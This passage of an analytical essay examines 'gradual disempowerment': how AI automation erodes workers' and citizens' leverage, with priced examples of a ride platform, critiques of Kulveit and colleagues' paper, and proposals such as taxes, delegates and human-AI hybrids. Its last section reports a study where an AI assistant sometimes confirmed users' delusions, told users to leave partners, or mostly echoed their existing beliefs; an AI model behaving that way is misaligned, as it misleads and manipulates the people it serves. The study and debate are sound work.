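This description fits the experiments well. Vaid kept the model fixed and changed the contents of the shared record, and cheating went from rare to almost universal. Shen and colleagues also kept the model fixed but changed how the work was divided. Readers can accept these results without deciding whether the teams were agents, because the researchers measured the code and proposals the teams produced.

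Kulveit's theory depends more on whether an organization can be an agent. Someone who thinks that only individuals are agents can describe a cult as a leader exploiting followers. That description fits well when the leader is getting rich, but less well when an organization's harmful rules have outlasted everyone who wrote them. The second case gives some reason to treat the organization as an agent, at least if doing so helps us predict how it will respond when members try to change the rules.

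## What happens when the system stops needing its people

Members who want to change an organization's rules can threaten to stop working. That threat depends on the system being unable to run without its people, which is the first premise of the four-premise argument. The premise was more or less true in the cases so far: Uber needed drivers, and Facebook needed moderators in Africa even when it did not need the ones in Nairobi. But Meta is now replacing moderators with software, which may have learned from decisions like theirs, and driverless cars could replace drivers.

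### How being needed protects people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that large systems treat people fairly well partly because they need them. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting, and they do it without trying, because the systems run on their labor and thought. The second way is implicit alignment.
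3. If AI replaces people's labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Misalignment in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

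Implicit alignment is roughly a participation constraint for a whole society. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. Governments have needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to build schools. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order. In culture, a belief that ruined its holders tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful belief could survive without healthy people to pass it on.

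Being needed has often done little to protect people, as the plantation example shows. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have committed terrible crimes while depending on human labor. They claim that this dependence still limited how badly societies could treat people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. This is plausible, but a system can treat people who can't leave very badly before it reaches that limit.

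In the third step, companies and governments that use AI come to need people less, which can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival. Expecting automation can also help bring it about. If firms stop training people for a job they think AI will soon do, there will be fewer skilled people to compete with the AI.

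### A machine that can make any trip

In the earlier example, a platform had three drivers and two trips to fill, and the drivers could do better than their outside options only by bargaining together. Suppose passengers pay $30 for each trip and each driver's outside option is worth $10. That leaves $20 per trip to divide, or $40 in all.

Now suppose the platform can use driverless cars for both trips, at $15 per trip. It can then earn $30 without any drivers. In the core, no group gets more than it adds to the total, so the drivers together can now get at most $40 − $30 = $10.

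| Cost of a driverless trip | What the platform earns without drivers | Most that united drivers can get above their outside options |
|---|---|---|
| No driverless cars | $0 | $40 |
| $25 | $10 | $30 |
| $15 | $30 | $10 |
| $10 | $40 | $0 |
| $8 | $44 | $0, and the platform hires no drivers |

The drivers are equally united in every row, but a strike achieves less and less. They can also lose most of their bargaining power before any of them loses a job. At $15, the platform still does better by hiring drivers for both trips, as long as they accept less than $15 each, so the number of drivers on the road stays the same.

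Automation of other jobs can make things worse for drivers by lowering what they could earn if they left. If that amount falls from $10 to $6, drivers can compete with an $8 driverless trip, but only by working for $8 or less. They would keep their jobs but be worse off than before. *Embodied AI* (2025) predicts a similar loss for physical work in general, with robots making employers less reliant on workers and less responsive to their needs.

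### Owning the machines

If the platform no longer pays drivers, its owners get the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. These owners could have AI invest the money for them, and governments could tax any money AI systems did earn. The critic expects power to concentrate among a few people, but doesn't think humanity as a whole would lose it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that shareholders already know little about how their companies work, yet the companies mostly act in their interests.

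This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it doesn't help the drivers much. At a return of 10% a year, someone would need $300,000 in shares to replace a wage of $30,000.

Even owning capital may protect people less than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. One of the paper's authors, replying to the critic, adds that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People can also own income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Small shareholders may be in a similar position. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), corporate governance often treats disagreement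 among shareholders as a disruption.

The critic also suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. This would be much better for the drivers than hoping they already own shares. They would also depend less on a new government decision every year, though a later government could still take the investments away.

### Votes and states that don't need taxpayers

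People who lose their jobs can still vote. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could help the drivers. If the government added a $7 tax to a driverless trip that cost $8, the platform would pay $15, and the drivers could again get a combined total of up to $10 more than their original outside options.

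Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and cooperation. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without relying much on ordinary taxpayers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

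*Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have kept most of their citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little political power. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence. Norway has a lot of oil and has remained democratic, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which supports the case for acting early.

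A state that supports its citizens with taxes on AI also gains power over them. Wages and property already depend on the state, but this dependence would be more dangerous, partly because a driver who loses a benefit today can look for work, while someone whose labor has no market value can't. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore right that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state.

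The critic also doubts that the leaders of the main AI companies and governments would let themselves lose power, since they could ask truthful AI systems for advice and coordinate with one another. The paper's author replies that people nominally in charge of large organizations often serve those organizations more than they control them. Another commenter objects that kings did not accept ceremonial roles without a fight. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed. A small elite would probably notice a serious threat to its power and fight it. But if only an elite kept control, the drivers would be hardly better off than if everyone had lost it.

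*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people routinely delegate decisions, and that letting AI make them is dangerous only if people permanently lose the ability to change the arrangement. It adds that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. This is a reason not to oppose every use of AI in government, but a slow change can also weaken people's ability to respond. For example, if drivers wait until driverless trips cost $8 before organizing a strike, the strike will no longer work.

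### Customers and AI delegates

Even if companies always need people as customers, this protects workers less than one might hope, because a company seldom relies on its own workers to buy what it sells. If drivers spend 2% of their pay on rides, a platform that cuts their pay by $100 loses only $2 in fares. If every company cut pay, they might all lose customers, but no single company could prevent this by paying its own workers more.

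Companies could also sell more to the owners of AI, or to one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which robots are the world's main producers and consumers, and stock markets reflect human prosperity less and less as they become dominated by industries where robots serve robots. The critic replies that humans will still do most of the buying if they own most of the wealth. That may be true, but companies would then have a reason to please wealthy people, not people who have lost their jobs.

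People might protect themselves better if each had an AI delegate to bargain and lobby for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates. Three drivers' delegates could quickly agree to bargain as one, which would be worth up to $40 to the drivers if the platform still needed them. But if a driverless trip costs $8, even perfect negotiators can't win the drivers anything from the platform. Delegates could still help the drivers campaign for a tax, although the platform could probably afford more capable delegates.

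Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more they cost, the more companies and countries gain by avoiding them. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### What the fall in workers' share of income shows

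If workers were already losing bargaining power, we would expect their share of income to fall, and in the United States it has. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports government figures for employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. This year may be the only one since 1929 when that share was below half.

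A different measure also shows a long decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a peak of 66.2% in late 1960.

Most of that decline came before today's AI systems. According to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), the share stayed around 63% for much of the postwar period, then started falling in the early 2000s. The drop since the pandemic has followed a path similar to the drops around recessions before 2000. It came from changes within industries, not from a shift toward industries that pay workers a smaller share. The bank's economists mention technology, the rise of very successful firms and higher markups (the gap between prices and costs)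 among the possible causes of the long decline.

AI may still have contributed to the latest fall in workers' share of income, and Phillips reports that some researchers think it is already squeezing pay. But in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost cutting and capital spending. The national figures can't separate the effect of AI from these other causes, so the share's fall below half is not evidence that AI is responsible.

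A lower share doesn't always mean lower pay either. If national income grows from 100 to 130 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their income rises from 60 to 65. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* calls the recent alarm "vastly misleading". But Daco estimates that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation in the second quarter of 2026, so at least recently, workers have had little growth to make up for their smaller share.

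Rising pay would not disprove the theory of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. Workers can gain at first if machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. A better test would compare similar workers whose employers gained access to AI at different times, and check whether their pay, safety or influence changed even when they kept their jobs.

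### Hybrid societies of people and AI

Some people hope that humans can avoid being replaced by joining with AI. Three members of a Google research team, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), expect intelligence to grow "like a city" rather than as a single giant mind. Their paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describes "centaurs", combinations of people and AI in which one person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of each may work together.

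Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. In one example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They want people to put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. For example, a labor department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's. Humans would remain in the loop, and no person or AI would regulate itself.

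This proposal relies mainly on the argument's third premise, that the people in a system steer it. The proposal would help workers if officials acted on what the labor department's AI found. But the scribe was in the loop too, and he didn't steer the economy whose accounts he kept. Evans and colleagues also compare a good institution to a courtroom, which works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If AIs can fill an institution's roles equally well, it can keep working without its people. The proposal needs a separate reason for keeping humans in the roles that matter, such as a law that reserves those roles for humans.

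A centaur can outperform an AI and still not protect the person in it. Suppose a person and an AI together produce $100 an hour, while the AI alone produces $80, so the person adds $20. If the person could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, the company would have to pay them at least that much to stay. It would then earn at most $70 an hour by keeping them and $80 by letting them go.

### Merging with machines

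An older proposal is to link people more closely with computers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that people might reach superhuman intelligence this way, and that it might be easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch. People would then take part in the change. But Vinge worried that amplifying some people's intelligence could create a sinister elite, since humans have inherited deadly habits of competition.

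The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected tiny machines in the brain to extend people's thinking until their intelligence was mostly nonbiological by a wide margin. He thought the result would still be human, because it would grow out of human civilization and carry on its values. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called merging with machines probably the best case. He feared that humans and a separate, smarter species would fight for dominance, and wanted a single team whose members all cared about one another's well-being.

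Kurzweil and Altman rely mostly on the second premise, that the parts share the objective of the whole. If the merged being is you, its success seems to be your success. But people can share an organization's objective even if the organization gives no weight to their interests, and joining someone's brain to a machine doesn't determine which part sets the goals. If the biological part supplied 1% of the thinking and slowed the rest down, the whole might do better without it. Altman's team would avoid this if its members did care about everyone's well-being, but then their concern, not the merger, would protect people.

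Vinge's version relies more on the third premise, because people who amplify their own intelligence might keep control of it. Someone who owned and understood the equipment could do so. Someone who rented it from a company might be more like a driver who depends on an app, except that logging off would mean losing part of their mind.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Many people already delegate some of their thinking and writing to AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Under the paper's definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill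 doesn't count by itself, because someone who navigates by GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

To protect privacy, AI models did the sorting. One model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person really values or does next. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret:

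| | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms that relatives and spies are persecuting the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The AI calls a partner toxic and tells the user to leave | None found |
| Actions | The AI writes a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Problems with beliefs most often involved the AI agreeing with something the user already thought, rather than making something up.

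In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average for conversations in which users had acted on the AI's words against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. But it was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false. So people's willingness to use an assistant is weak evidence that it serves them, just as drivers' willingness to work for a company is weak evidence that the company serves them.

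The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models had changed, but different people may also have been using them or leaving ratings, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who came to regret a decision months later. It also can't show whether the same people would have made better decisions without AI.

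Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI acting alone. If these teams do more work but express their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from human values while people still seem to be doing it. In one of their examples, a resident who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about a development there. Officials will take the comment as the resident's opinion even if it doesn't reflect the resident's view. If 500 residents do the same and the AI makes the same mistake each time, officials will see 500 people who seem to agree.

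The study doesn't test this suggestion, because it doesn't compare teams with people working alone, or a team's work with what its members would have wanted on reflection. Its low rates for software development are mildly reassuring about one common kind of work. Still, the suggestion undermines the third premise in a new way. The AI has decided what the comment says, even though the resident signs and sends it and still has the right to rewrite it.
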